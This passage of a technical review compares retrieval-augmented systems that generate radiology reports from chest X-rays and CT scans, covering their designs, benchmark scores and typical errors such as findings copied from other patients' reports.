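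Ramesh and colleagues therefore cleaned the collection. They edited 103 reports by hand and used most of them to train a small language model to mark each word "keep" or "remove". Running it over all the reports cut keywords from 259,376 to 82,074. They had also considered rewriting the text with GPT-3, but estimated that doing so for the whole collection would cost $92,000. A cheaper version that rewrote only flagged sentences matched the hand-edited reports less well than deletion did (F1 of 0.56 versus 0.84).

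Deletion works for a phrase like "no interval change from prior CT", which describes only the comparison. It fails for "heart size is stable", because a reader can't tell from the sentence whether the heart was normal or enlarged. Someone has to look at the image and write a new description. The cleaned collection also contains fragments without a verb, such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." One radiologist had written that an abnormality might be due to earlier radiotherapy but that a recurrence of cancer was possible. The program deleted the harmless explanation, apparently because it contained the word "changes", and left "however, of malignancy cannot be excluded".

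Ramesh and colleagues retrained CXR-RePaiR on the cleaned reports and called the result CXR-ReDonE. They tested it on 2,192 images whose reference reports a radiologist and two medical students had edited to remove comparisons. Cleaning raised RadGraph F1 from 0.0895 to 0.0925 when the system copied whole reports and from 0.1083 to 0.1112 when it combined three sentences. These gains are tiny, and they come partly from the removal of comparisons from the reference reports as well.

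Cleaning also leaves the other patient's findings in the report. In one example, the reference report describes a catheter that ends in the heart's right atrium, and surgical wires and clips. CXR-ReDonE returned a report with the catheter ending where the vein enters the atrium, no wires or clips, and a feeding tube that the reference doesn't mention.

CXR-RePaiR reduces the image and the report to one embedding each before comparing them, which loses detail. *Multimodal Image-Text Matching Improves Retrieval-based Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (Jeong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) introduced X-REM, which improves the matching by using a model that processes the image and a candidate report together and scores how well they match. This lets the model relate particular words to particular parts of the image. But the model has to run again for every pair, whereas CXR-RePaiR can compute the embeddings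 of stored reports in advance. X-REM takes the ten best reports, uses a second model to discard irrelevant ones, and joins up to two of the rest. In a human evaluation, it produced more error-free reports than the baseline retrieval method, and its errors were less severe on average.

Song and colleagues later ran all three systems on the same MIMIC-CXR images, generating only the impression. CheXbert F1 was 0.347 for CXR-RePaiR, 0.333 for CXR-ReDonE and 0.408 for X-REM. Better matching raised the score, but removing comparisons did not, as expected, because CheXbert has no label for them. More recent systems generally give the retrieved text to a language model instead of copying it. FactMM-RAG, for example, still retrieves a whole report but gives it to the generator along with the new image.

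### Retrieving phrases

Park and colleagues' system, RA-RRG, splits reports into phrases before searching them. RadGraph first extracts the clinical terms from the findings section. A program then joins each term to its modifiers, adding "no" before absent findings and "maybe" before uncertain ones. These phrases are often clumsy or repetitive, and many still contain words like "unchanged". Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, therefore uses the original report to rewrite them as cleaner phrases that describe only the current image. For example, "A right thoracostomy tube is unchanged in position" becomes "right thoracostomy tube in place". (A thoracostomy tube drains air or fluid from the chest.) The average image has about seven phrases.

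A single embedding for the whole image would be a poor way to search for seven separate findings. RA-RRG instead has 50 learned queries, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. It uses each query to extract information from the image and produce an embedding for one possible phrase, along with a probability that the report should contain such a phrase. The queries are not assigned to particular findings by hand.

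During training, the program has to decide which query should be responsible for which phrase in the radiologist's report. It does this with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing the members of two sets. Write *v*ᵢ for the embedding of phrase *i*, *e*ⱼ for the embedding that query *j* produces, and *p*ⱼ for that query's probability. The algorithm gives each phrase a different query and makes the total of these scores as high as possible:

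score(i, j) = 0.5 × pⱼ + cos(vᵢ, eⱼ)

For the phrase "mild cardiomegaly", a query with a probability of 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 scores 1.05, while one with a probability of 0.3 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 scores 0.95. If no other phrase competes for the first query, it is paired with "mild cardiomegaly" even though its embedding is less similar. Training then raises the probabilities of the paired queries, lowers those of the others, and moves each paired embedding closer to its phrase.

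A contrastive loss also pushes embeddings away from the wrong phrases. Park and colleagues penalise a pair less if its two phrases are similar, to limit the false negatives described earlier, such as "no pneumothorax" in two patients' reports.

For a new X-ray, the program keeps the queries with a probability above 0.4 and fetches the closest stored phrase for each. Unlike in a top-k search, the number of phrases depends on the image. Lowering the threshold retrieves more of the patient's true findings but also more false ones. Park and colleagues chose 0.4 because example-based F1 peaked there. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a hospital more worried about missed findings than false alarms might prefer a lower threshold.

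GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI language model with no special training for the task, then turns the phrases into a report. Its prompt contains one worked example and an instruction to avoid comparisons. About 485 reports cost one dollar.

The choice of language model hardly matters. Micro-averaged CheXbert F1 was 58.2 with a version of Llama that has only 3 billion weights and 58.5 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o score was the highest among the models Park and colleagues compared, narrowly ahead of the parametric model M4CXR at 58.1. The lead in macro-averaged F1 was larger, at 41.7 against 39.8 for the next best, Med-PaLM M.

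RA-RRG also took much less computing time to train. Its retriever took 18 hours on one graphics processor, while M4CXR and LLaVA-Rad each needed more than 200 processor-hours. The processors were not all of the same type, and the 18 hours don't include running Llama over the training reports to extract the phrases.

### Sentences and phrases compared

Park and colleagues also trained the same kind of retriever on three units. In this experiment, the program joined what it retrieved into a report without using a language model.

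| Retrieved unit | CheXbert micro-F1 | CheXbert macro-F1 | RadGraph F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 57.3 | 37.7 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| RadGraph phrases | 56.7 | 40.1 | 23.6 | 18.9 |
| Phrases rewritten by Llama | 57.2 | 41.2 | 25.6 | 22.3 |

Micro-F1 was almost the same for all three. Phrases did better on macro-F1, so their advantage is mainly in the rarer conditions. One likely reason is that a phrase can go into the report by itself, while a sentence about a rare finding often mentions other findings too, and the combination seldom fits a new patient.

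The difference in comparative hallucinations was far larger. With sentence retrieval, 73.46% of the reports contained "unchanged", compared with 0.03%, or one report in 3,858, with the complete phrase system. Ramesh and colleagues had found the word in only 28.5% of real MIMIC-CXR reports, so sentence retrieval used it much more often than radiologists did, probably because the system chooses many sentences separately and only one of them has to contain "unchanged" for the word to appear in the report.

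Shorter units don't explain the whole improvement. The RadGraph phrases are just as short but still include "unchanged". Llama's instructions were to remove comparisons from the phrases, and GPT-4o's were not to write any. Cleaning sentences in the same way might give much of the same benefit, but the experiment didn't test this.

One keyword, "increased", remained common, appearing in 19.1% of the phrase system's reports. About a third of these uses were in "increased interstitial markings", which means the fine lines in the lungs are more prominent than normal. A radiologist can see that on a single film, so counting keywords overstates the problem.

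### Retrieval errors reach the report

GPT-4o doesn't receive the X-ray. Park and colleagues measured the effect of this by scoring both the retrieved phrases and the report GPT-4o wrote from them.

| | F1 | Recall | Precision | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved phrases, joined | 0.588 | 0.681 | 0.517 | 0.257 |
| Report written by GPT-4o | 0.585 | 0.671 | 0.519 | 0.267 |

The first three columns, which are micro-averaged CheXbert scores, barely change. GPT-4o removed a few findings, some right and some wrong, but left nearly all the errors. A precision of 0.519 means that almost half of the positive labels in the finished reports were not positive in the radiologists' reports.

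Results vary widely by condition. The retrieved phrases had a recall of 0.895 and a precision of 0.604 for pleural effusion. For pneumothorax, which can be an emergency, recall was 0.615 and precision 0.277, so the system missed more than a third of cases and most of those it reported were false positives. It also missed about four in five fractures and lung lesions.

Park and colleagues show how such errors reach the draft. In one case, the retriever returned "pulmonary vascular congestion" (swollen blood vessels in the lungs) for a patient whose report doesn't mention it, and the draft included the phrase. In another, the radiologist described low lung volumes, but the retriever returned the opposite finding, "hyperinflated lung volumes", and the draft repeated it. CheXbert has no label for lung volume, so its F1 score would not reflect this second error.

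The second case also had a side view, which Park and colleagues searched separately. The search for the front view returned "no pleural effusion" and the search for the side view returned "small bilateral pleural effusions". The prompt instructed GPT-4o to trust the front view in a conflict, but GPT-4o reported both findings. The radiologist had seen small effusions on both sides, so following the instruction would have removed a correct finding. Phrases from several images are easy to combine, but a language model without the images can't tell which of two conflicting phrases is right.

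The system also can't retrieve a phrase for a finding if no training report contains one. On the Indiana collection, IU X-Ray, macro-F1 fell from 41.7 to 26.6. Park and colleagues attribute this drop partly to RadGraph, which helped to extract the phrases, and the CheXbert labels used for scoring, because both were developed on other hospitals' reports. No radiologist evaluated the drafts.

### What gets lost in a phrase

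Cutting a report into phrases can change its meaning before the search begins. In an example from Park and colleagues, a report describes a dark area beside the heart that "remains difficult" to interpret and could be either air under the skin or a pneumothorax. Llama split this into two phrases, one for each possibility. If the retriever selects only the second, the new patient's report will mention a possible pneumothorax without the less serious alternative, which retrieving the whole sentence would have kept.

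In the same report, the borders of the heart and the central chest "remain minimally changed", but Llama wrote that they were "unremarkable". "Minimally changed" compares two films, and the borders may have looked abnormal on both. Ramesh and colleagues met the same problem with "heart size is stable", but here Llama replaced the missing information with a guess, and its fluent wording gives no sign that anything was missing.

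Even the worked example in the extraction prompt changes the meaning of a report. The original report describes a small effusion as "likely unchanged", but the example's answer is "maybe small right pleural effusion". The radiologist was unsure whether the effusion had changed, and the answer turns this into doubt about whether it existed.

These losses have to be weighed against the pacemakers, feeding tubes and comparisons that whole reports bring in from other patients. Small units seem the better choice for a generator without the image, because it can't check whether a retrieved finding applies to the current patient. A generator with the image could in principle reject a feeding tube that isn't there, so it can make more use of longer text that shows how radiologists connect and qualify their findings. Facts that the image doesn't show, such as earlier radiotherapy, still have to come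 from the patient's own record.

### Using labels to guide retrieval

Song and colleagues' system, LaB-RAG, combines whole reports with labels. It predicts CheXbert labels from the new X-ray and retrieves only reports with the same set of labels. The prompt gives each retrieved report with its labels and ends with the new patient's predicted labels. Mistral-7B, an unmodified language model with about 7 billion weights, then writes the report without receiving the X-ray.

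The predicted labels may be wrong, but unlike the retrieved reports, they are about the new patient. Adding only the labels to the prompt raised CheXbert F1 for the findings section on MIMIC-CXR from 0.409 to 0.497, about as much as the filter alone did. The full system's F1 was almost the same with three or five retrieved reports (0.524) as with ten (0.523). The labels evidently supply most of what this metric measures. The gain carried over only partly to the Stanford data, where F1 rose from 0.441 to 0.505 for impressions but fell from 0.459 to 0.451 for findings. The findings result is weak evidence because only 61 of the Stanford test reports had a findings section.

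A label contains no detail. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the patient had a moderately enlarged heart and a catheter inserted through the right arm, with its tip in the upper part of the large vein above the heart. LaB-RAG's draft described "moderate-to-severe" enlargement and a catheter inserted through the neck, with its tip in the lower part of that vein. The draft's CheXbert F1 was a perfect 1.0 because the labels "support devices" and "cardiomegaly" were both correct, but its RadGraph F1 was 0.48.

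The generator had no source for the details except other patients' reports and the language model itself. Across the test set, LaB-RAG's RadGraph F1 was 0.187, below the 0.215 to 0.247 of three parametric models. Better labels would not solve this, since RadGraph F1 rose only to 0.219 even when Song and colleagues used labels from the radiologist's own report.

### Combining a whole report with phrases

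Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AR-RRG*, try to keep the structure of a whole report and the precision of phrases. Their system works in five steps:

1. A detector draws boxes around suspected abnormalities of eight types.
2. The program finds the ten stored X-rays most similar to the new one. If more than six of those patients had a condition, it adds the condition to the list of findings.
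3. It retrieves one whole report whose labels match the list, to serve as a template. If none matches exactly, it accepts a report that covers all the listed findings but may include others.
4. For each box, it retrieves three phrases that radiologists used for similar-looking abnormalities.
5. A version of Mistral-7B with extra training on X-rays and reports receives the template, the phrases, the list and a compressed form of the image, and writes the report.

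Zhang and colleagues added the components one at a time and scored the results on MIMIC-CXR:

| Version | CheXbert micro-F1 | CheXbert macro-F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 0.543 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| With template | 0.548 | 0.172 | 0.145 |
| With template and phrases | 0.526 | 0.185 | 0.221 |
| With template, phrases and vote | 0.582 | 0.250 | 0.226 |
| Full system, with image and extra training | 0.630 | 0.348 | 0.352 |

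The template alone added very little. The phrases improved RadGraph F1 considerably, so the drafts matched more of the radiologists' detail, but micro-F1 fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the style of the retrieved text interfered with the clinical content. The detector is another possible cause. It scored 69.1 out of 100 for locating enlarged hearts, but only 23.4 for pleural effusions and 4.5 for atelectasis. If a box is wrong, the program still retrieves three phrases that describe an abnormality there.

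The vote among similar patients more than recovered the lost micro-F1. It also depends more directly on other patients' diagnoses than any other part of the system does. If seven of the ten nearest patients had an effusion, the program adds an effusion to the list even if the detector found none. Across the test set, the vote added a net 1,087 correct labels and 625 false ones, so 63.5% of the added labels were correct. The share was 69.4% for effusion, 48.4% for an enlarged heart and 25.0% for consolidation.

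In one example, a patient in intensive care had a breathing tube, a feeding tube and a catheter in a neck vein. The detector doesn't look for devices, and the version without the vote wrote "No support devices are present." Most of the similar patients had devices, so the vote added them, and the new draft named all three correctly. That was a good guess for a patient in intensive care, but across the test set, more than a third of the device labels that the vote added were false.

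The full AR-RRG system has a higher micro-F1 than RA-RRG (0.630 against 0.585) but a lower macro-F1 (0.348 against 0.417). The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues tested on 3,403 front views and Park and colleagues on 3,858 images from all angles. Still, the pattern fits the two designs, because AR-RRG's detector covers eight types of abnormality, so rarer findings depend on the vote or the generator, whereas RA-RRG can retrieve any of its 243,064 phrases.

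AR-RRG's last step gives the generator both access to the image and extra training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Together they raised RadGraph F1 by 0.126, more than the 0.087 gained from the template, phrases and vote combined.

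## How the generator combines retrieved cases with the new patient's data

If a retrieved report mentions a pacemaker, the generator can tell whether the new patient has one only if its input also includes information about her, such as her X-ray, a radiologist's written findings, or a draft that another model wrote from the X-ray. Some systems don't give the generator any of these inputs.

### Retrieved text alone

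*Retrieval Augmented Chest X-Ray Report Generation using OpenAI GPT models* (Ranjit, Ganapathy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. The system uses the retriever from CXR-ReDonE but gives the results to a language model instead of copying them into the report. The retriever compares the new X-ray with stored impressions and returns a whole impression or up to three sentences. GPT-4, or one of two older OpenAI models, then writes a new impression from this text without receiving the X-ray.

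In the prompt for GPT-4, Ranjit and colleagues describe the retrieved sentences as "findings from the radiology image", although they come from other patients' reports. GPT-4 can remove repetition and contradictions, but it has nothing to check the sentences against. In one example, the retriever returned one sentence reporting moderate pulmonary oedema and another reporting mild oedema and a small right pleural effusion. GPT-4 wrote "mild", which agreed with the radiologist, but it also kept the effusion, which the radiologist's impression doesn't mention.

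With three retrieved sentences, GPT-4 raised BERTScore from 0.228 to 0.287. BERTScore compares the word embeddings of two texts, so synonyms can match. RadGraph F1 fell slightly, from 0.135 to 0.127. Deleting a wrong finding raises F1 by improving precision, so the score could have risen without the model inventing findings, contrary to what Ranjit and colleagues argue. But GPT-4 had no way to identify which findings were wrong.

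The clearest benefit was tidier text. GPT-4 left out all 40 follow-up recommendations and 80 of the 87 references to earlier studies that appeared in the retrieved text. A radiologist who reviewed 40 cases found fewer duplicated and incoherent statements in GPT-4's reports than in the copied ones. Most of the remaining errors concerned tubes, drains and cardiac devices.

The radiologist noted no hallucinations, but this only meant that the findings in the output also appeared in the retrieved sentences, so an effusion copied from another patient would pass. Ranjit and colleagues also ran an automatic check with Semb, the cosine similarity between CheXbert's embeddings of two reports. The average Semb between output and retrieved text was 0.85, and they found no hallucinations in the lowest-scoring cases they inspected. In one of these cases, however, the model changed "atelectasis versus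 consolidation which could represent pneumonia" to "atelectasis and consolidation likely due to pneumonia", which reports both alternatives as findings and makes pneumonia likely rather than possible.

RA-RRG and LaB-RAG also use a generator without the image, though LaB-RAG's prompt at least includes labels predicted from the new X-ray.

### A radiologist's findings and matched examples

A generator that doesn't receive the image is much better placed if a radiologist has already read the scan. In *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* (Sorin, Collins and colleagues, 2026), language models received the findings section of a report and wrote the impression. The reports came from Mayo Clinic hospitals and described CT pulmonary angiography, a scan of the lung arteries used mainly to look for clots (pulmonary embolism).

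Sorin and colleagues stored 11,399 reports and kept 599 for testing. For each test report, the program turned the findings into an embedding and searched for the stored reports with the most similar findings. It then put 3, 5 or 10 of these into the prompt, each with its findings and impression, as examples of the task. They compared this with a prompt that had no examples and with one that had the same 3, 5 or 10 randomly chosen examples every time.

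They ran GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at three temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable word. The ranges below cover the different settings.

| Metric | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, matched examples | Llama, no examples | Llama, matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.35–0.37 | 0.44–0.47 | 0.25–0.37 | 0.37–0.50 |
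| ROUGE-2 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.26–0.29 | 0.09–0.17 | 0.20–0.32 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.26–0.27 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.17–0.28 | 0.29–0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.27–0.30 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.12–0.30 | 0.26–0.44 |

ROUGE-1 counts single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. Random examples also improved the scores, but matched examples scored higher in every configuration. Both models did best with ten matched examples at temperature 0.

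These metrics measure how closely the wording matches the radiologist's. In one test case, the radiologist's impression was "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism. Mild bibasilar atelectasis." (Bibasilar means at the base of both lungs.) With matched examples, GPT-4o wrote exactly that and scored 1. Without examples, it gave the same two main results in 27 words, starting with "No evidence of pulmonary embolus" and also mentioning several normal structures. Only four of its words match the eight in the radiologist's impression, so its ROUGE-1 score is 2 × 4 / (27 + 8), or 0.23.

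ROUGE-1 also hardly penalises a reversed diagnosis. With "Positive" in place of "Negative", the matching impression would still score 0.88.

A radiologist reviewed the 50 impressions with the lowest ROUGE-L from each model. For GPT-4o, 37 of the 50 had the wrong priorities or redundant details, 5 contained hallucinations and 3 left out something important. For Llama, 34 were cut off or malformed, 9 contained hallucinations and 4 had omissions. Because the radiologist saw only the worst-scoring impressions, these figures are not error rates for all the output, and the review would have missed a high-scoring impression with a reversed diagnosis. The review also did not compare hallucinations with and without matched examples. Sorin and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether the impressions were more correct or safer.

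The random split of the data may also have raised the scores. The 11,998 reports came from 10,681 patients, and the split did not keep each patient's reports together, so the database could contain a test patient's own report from a few months earlier. The search would tend to choose that report because its findings would probably be similar, and its impression might need few changes. Retrieving it is useful in practice, but doesn't show whether *other* patients' reports help.

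This probably doesn't explain the whole gain. At most 22% of the reports can come from patients with more than one report, and that maximum assumes each of those patients had exactly two. GPT-4o's ROUGE-1 rose by about 0.10 on average, so if only those reports had benefited, their scores would have had to rise by about 0.45 on average. Keeping all of a patient's reports on the same side of the split would have avoided this uncertainty.

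### How examples convey local style

The retrieved examples are part of the text that the model continues, so they make similar wording more probable without changing the model's weights. Radiologists at Mayo often write "Negative for acute pulmonary embolism", a phrase that does not appear in the published examples of what GPT-4o wrote without retrieval.

Examples also show the model what to leave out. For one patient, GPT-4o without examples listed calcified granulomas (small, usually harmless scars), a normal aorta and normal lymph nodes. With matched examples, it wrote only "No acute findings", as the radiologist had done. Sorin and colleagues say matched examples show "how we talk about this kind of case". A fixed set of examples can convey the hospital's usual phrases, but if most of them describe clots, they won't show how short an impression should be when the scan is normal.

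Deciding what to leave out is also a clinical judgement. In another case, the radiologist wrote a single sentence saying that the scan showed no clot. GPT-4o wrote nine points, even with matched examples, and one of them recommended an ultrasound for a 12 × 7 mm thyroid nodule. ROUGE-L was only 0.059. Mentioning the nodule lowers this score because it is extra text, whether or not the referring doctor needed to know about it. If a hospital's radiologists routinely omit something important, matched examples will make the model more likely to omit it too.

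In this design, the prompt contains both the retrieved examples and the new patient's findings, so the generator can compare them. If an example impression mentions a clot and the findings exclude one, the generator can detect the conflict. But it has no way to check the findings themselves, so it cannot recover a clot that the radiologist missed.

### Similar patients' clinical notes

The same approach can also help with documents unrelated to imaging. *Enhancing Clinical Note Generation with ICD-10, Clinical Ontology Knowledge Graphs, and Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes a system that uses GPT-4 to write clinical notes from patient information and ICD-10 codes, the standard international codes for diagnoses. The system searches embeddings of 750 clinical cases using the new patient's codes or short text references linked to them. It adds the ten most similar cases to the prompt as examples,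 along with relations between the diagnoses from a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical concepts.

The test used only six cases, each shorter than 200 words, which is far too few to show whether the examples improved the notes.

Diagnosis codes also contain much less information about a patient than a radiologist's findings do. A code for pneumonia doesn't include the patient's temperature, antibiotic or length of stay. If the rest of the input lacks these details too, the generator should leave them out, but it could easily copy "fever of 39 °C" from a similar patient's note instead.

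The missing details are often in the patient's own record. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (2026) discusses systems that search this record for notes about a given medical problem and add only those to the prompt, because the full record is often too long. The main danger is that the search misses something, such as the only note that mentions an allergy, and the generator then can't take the allergy into account.

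### Training a generator on the image and retrieved reports

Sun and colleagues trained FactMM-RAG's generator with both the X-ray and a retrieved report in its input. If the radiologist's actual report has *T* words or word fragments *y*₁ to *y*_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p( yₜ | earlier words, image, retrieved report ), summed over t = 1 to T

Training teaches the generator how much to rely on the retrieved text. Suppose the retrieved reports mention a pacemaker for 100 training patients, but only 60 of them have one. If the generator ignored the X-rays, it could do no better than assign a pacemaker a probability of 0.6 in all 100 cases. If it uses the X-rays, it can raise the probability for the 60 patients and lower it for the other 40, which reduces the loss. So training rewards checking the text against the image, provided the image encoder preserves the relevant detail.

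When the encoder loses a faint finding, the generator relies on the retrieved text to the extent that such text was reliable during training. If the retriever is less accurate at another hospital, the generator will rely on it too much. Training with deliberately mismatched reports can reduce this problem. The generator may not correct errors in the retrieved text even when it has the image. For example, FactMM-RAG's CheXbert F1 was about the same with the generator as without it.

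Zhang and colleagues use the same general approach in AR-RRG, but their generator receives the X-ray as only 16 tokens, which are lists of numbers that enter the language model in place of words. An encoder with fixed weights processes the image, and a second component compresses the result into these tokens. Zhang and colleagues then train a small set of additional weights in the language model. If a finding comes only from the vote among similar patients, it has no box on the image, so the generator receives no phrases for it and can check it against the X-ray only through the 16 tokens.

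A generator with the image still has to trust retrieved text about anything the image doesn't show.

### Gathering evidence before writing

Qi, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *EviAgent*, use a general-purpose model without additional training and give it tools. Their system is an agent, a program in which a language model decides which tools to run and uses the results to choose the next step. The model is Qwen3-VL-8B, which has about 8 billion weights and accepts images. For a chest X-ray, it works roughly as follows:

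1. The model makes a plan.
2. A classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR lists the conditions it detects.
3. Other tools identify the direction of the view, draw boxes around suspected abnormalities and outline structures.
4. For each suspected condition, the program searches a separate set of 50 MIMIC-CXR cases. It keeps the four best reports overall.
5. The model condenses the results into a list of evidence and writes the report from it.

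The model writes the report once and does not revise it. The evidence list lets the model compare retrieved reports with what the tools found in the new X-ray, but the model relies on those findings being correct. Qi and colleagues removed one component at a time to see how much each contributed. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

| Version | Semb, MIMIC-CXR | Semb, CheXpert Plus | Semb, IU X-Ray | Inverse RadCliQ, IU X-Ray |
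|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.6 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 110.2 |
| Without retrieval | 43.4 | 28.4 | 50.4 | 91.8 |
| Without localisation | 43.0 | 29.9 | 51.5 | 104.6 |
| Without classifier | 23.1 | 27.5 | 43.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 26.1 | 27.3 | 46.5 | 74.7 |

On MIMIC-CXR, removing the classifier lowered Semb by 20.5 points, while removing retrieval lowered it by only 0.2. Part of the classifier's effect comes through retrieval, because its labels help determine which sets of cases the program searches. Retrieval mattered more on CheXpert Plus, the Stanford collection, where removing it lowered Semb by 2.0 points and removing the classifier lowered it by 2.9.

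On IU X-Ray, retrieval added only 1.8 points to Semb but 18.4 to inverse RadCliQ, a combined metric that also measures similarity in wording. As in the Mayo study, much of the benefit may therefore come from matching the style of the reports, although here the examples came from a different hospital than the test patients.

Qi and colleagues present the evidence list as a way to trace errors. In one case, the radiologist described mild congestion and opacities at the base of both lungs, but the draft reported pulmonary oedema and an opacity on the left. The list shows that the localisation tool had marked only the left lung and that the classifier had reported oedema, so a developer can see which tools to improve.

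The same draft also names the wrong tube. The patient had a tracheostomy tube, which enters the windpipe through the neck, but the draft describes an endotracheal tube, which normally goes in through the mouth. The list doesn't show where the error came from. The classifier had supplied only "support devices", and the list records that the program found contexts for oedema and support devices without naming or quoting the reports. The wrong tube could have come from one of those reports or from Qwen itself.

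### Drafting first and revising afterwards

A system can also write a draft from the image and then use similar cases to revise it. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, do this for chest CT, with models named after the ranks of doctors in an American hospital:

1. The "resident", a trained model with access to the scan, drafts a report on ten regions of the body.
2. The program searches for similar cases in several ways, by image, by text and by predicted abnormalities. Each search returns three cases.
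3. Three "fellows", which are copies of GPT-4.1, revise the draft using the retrieved reports.
4. An "attending", GPT-4o, merges the revisions. The fellows state whether they agree and how confident they are, and the attending can revise the report again.

The prompts for the fellows and the attending contain the draft and text derived from the retrieved reports, but not the scan. Lin and colleagues instruct the fellows to look for discrepancies between the draft and the retrieved reports and make any necessary changes. But two patients' reports should differ wherever the patients do. The draft is the fellows' only description of the new patient, so they can't tell whether a finding is missing because the resident overlooked it or because the patient doesn't have it.

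Even so, F1 for 18 abnormalities on 1,564 test scans rose from 0.219 for the resident's drafts to 0.332 after one round with a single fellow, and to 0.399 for the full system. BLEU-1 rose only from 0.469 to 0.482. The clinical labels changed much more than the wording, which is nearly the opposite of the Mayo result.

One reason may be that models of this type leave out so many findings. The six earlier models in the comparison had recall between 0.07 and 0.18, compared with 0.34 for MARCH. Similar cases can help fill in what is missing, but adding common findings also helps by itself. Lung nodules were present in 697 of the test scans (45%), so a program that added a nodule to every report would score an F1 of 0.62 on that label without any information about the patients. The gain can't all come from careless additions, because MARCH also had the highest precision in the comparison, at 0.495,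 although about half of its positive labels still did not match the radiologists' reports. Lin and colleagues did not test revision with randomly chosen reports, which would have shown how much the similarity of the cases contributed.

In the main example, the resident wrote in the draft that the lungs contained no nodules. The fellows added a few millimetre-sized nodules and widened airways, which stayed in the final report. Since no reviser had the scan, these additions must have come from the retrieved reports or from the language models. The search used the scan, but an embedding of a whole chest CT may easily fail to capture nodules that small.

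Adding more fellows to the discussion in MARCH doesn't supply the missing evidence. In a test on 100 scans, F1 was 0.323 with one fellow, 0.337 with ten and 0.327 with twenty. In the hospital routine that MARCH imitates, a senior radiologist can settle a disagreement by looking at the scan.

In *MAC-RRG* (Wang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), the system drafts a report, extracts the body parts and disorders the draft mentions, and looks these up in a knowledge graph and a collection of 393 short texts. The generator then writes a new report from the X-ray and the retrieved material. It doesn't receive the draft, so a mistake there can affect the final report only by changing what the system retrieves. For instance, if the draft omits a disorder, the system won't look it up.

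Wang and colleagues made the short texts by summarising questions and answers about chest X-rays. They call the texts medical knowledge rather than similar cases, but some still describe a particular image. In one example, the draft mentions a small left effusion, and a retrieved text describes effusions on both sides, with more fluid on the right. The generator can compare the retrieved text with the X-ray, whereas MARCH's revisers could not check text against a scan. On CheXpert Plus, the complete system raised clinical F1 from 0.260 to 0.295, precision from 0.315 to 0.350 and recall from 0.224 to 0.274. The gain is smaller than MARCH's, but the two systems started from different models and worked on different kinds of scan.

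## Retrieval compared with models that write from their weights alone

The fairest way to test retrieval is to run the same generator with and without retrieved cases. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the image encoder, the training data or the language model. In such tests, the benefit has ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of the score, depending mainly on how well the generator performed without retrieval.

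### The same generator with and without retrieval

In *Concept-Enhanced Multimodal RAG*, Soda, Salmè and colleagues (2026) tested two generators on MIMIC-CXR, first with the X-ray alone and then with the reports of the three most similar cases added. Both use the language model Mistral-7B. One is LLaVA-Med, which had general medical training, and the other combines Mistral with the chest X-ray encoder CXR-CLIP. They tested each generator before and after fine-tuning (further training on the task).

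| Generator | Micro-F1, X-ray only | Micro-F1, with retrieval | Macro-F1, X-ray only | Macro-F1, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med, before fine-tuning | 0.255 | 0.498 | 0.113 | 0.314 |
| LLaVA-Med, fine-tuned | 0.470 | 0.477 | 0.266 | 0.287 |
| Mistral with CXR-CLIP, before fine-tuning | 0.213 | 0.489 | 0.101 | 0.309 |
| Mistral with CXR-CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.393 | 0.477 | 0.215 | 0.293 |

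Retrieval nearly doubled LLaVA-Med's micro-F1 before fine-tuning but added only 0.007 afterwards, probably because retrieved reports show the generator which findings to expect and how to describe them, and fine-tuning on the same collection teaches much the same. With retrieval, LLaVA-Med scored slightly higher before fine-tuning than after. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) found that retrieval also doubled the score of another generator without fine-tuning, from 0.201 to 0.402 on 100 examinations. However, reports from clinically mismatched cases cut its score to 0.043.

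The fine-tuned CXR-CLIP version gained more (0.084), even though the search used the same encoder as the generator and so had no extra information about the patient. Retrieval probably put information from the image into a form the language model could use more easily. Five keywords derived from the image embedding worked slightly better than three whole reports, with a micro-F1 of 0.486.

FactMM-RAG's fine-tuned generator gained even more, about 0.11 on five labels, apparently because of its retriever. With CXR-CLIP as the retriever, the generator gained only 0.005. Soda and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, which also retrieved with CXR-CLIP, gained 0.013 on the same labels. The test sets differ, but both results suggest that an ordinary retriever adds little to a fine-tuned generator.

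Extra training can also achieve as much as retrieval. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, gave one copy of their generator retrieved findings and trained another for the same additional time without them. The two copies had similar clinical scores. Their full system is more selective. It drafts a report, keeps the findings that a separate classifier confirms, and adds only those positive findings from two retrieved reports that are not already among them. The generator then lists the patient's findings before it writes the final report.

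Most of RADAR's improvement came from changes other than retrieval. A second round of training, which taught the generator to list findings first, raised micro-F1 from 0.565 to 0.624 without any retrieved text. Adding retrieved findings to the otherwise complete system raised micro-F1 only from 0.626 to 0.627, but raised macro-F1 from 0.447 to 0.460, so the benefit was mostly in the less common conditions.

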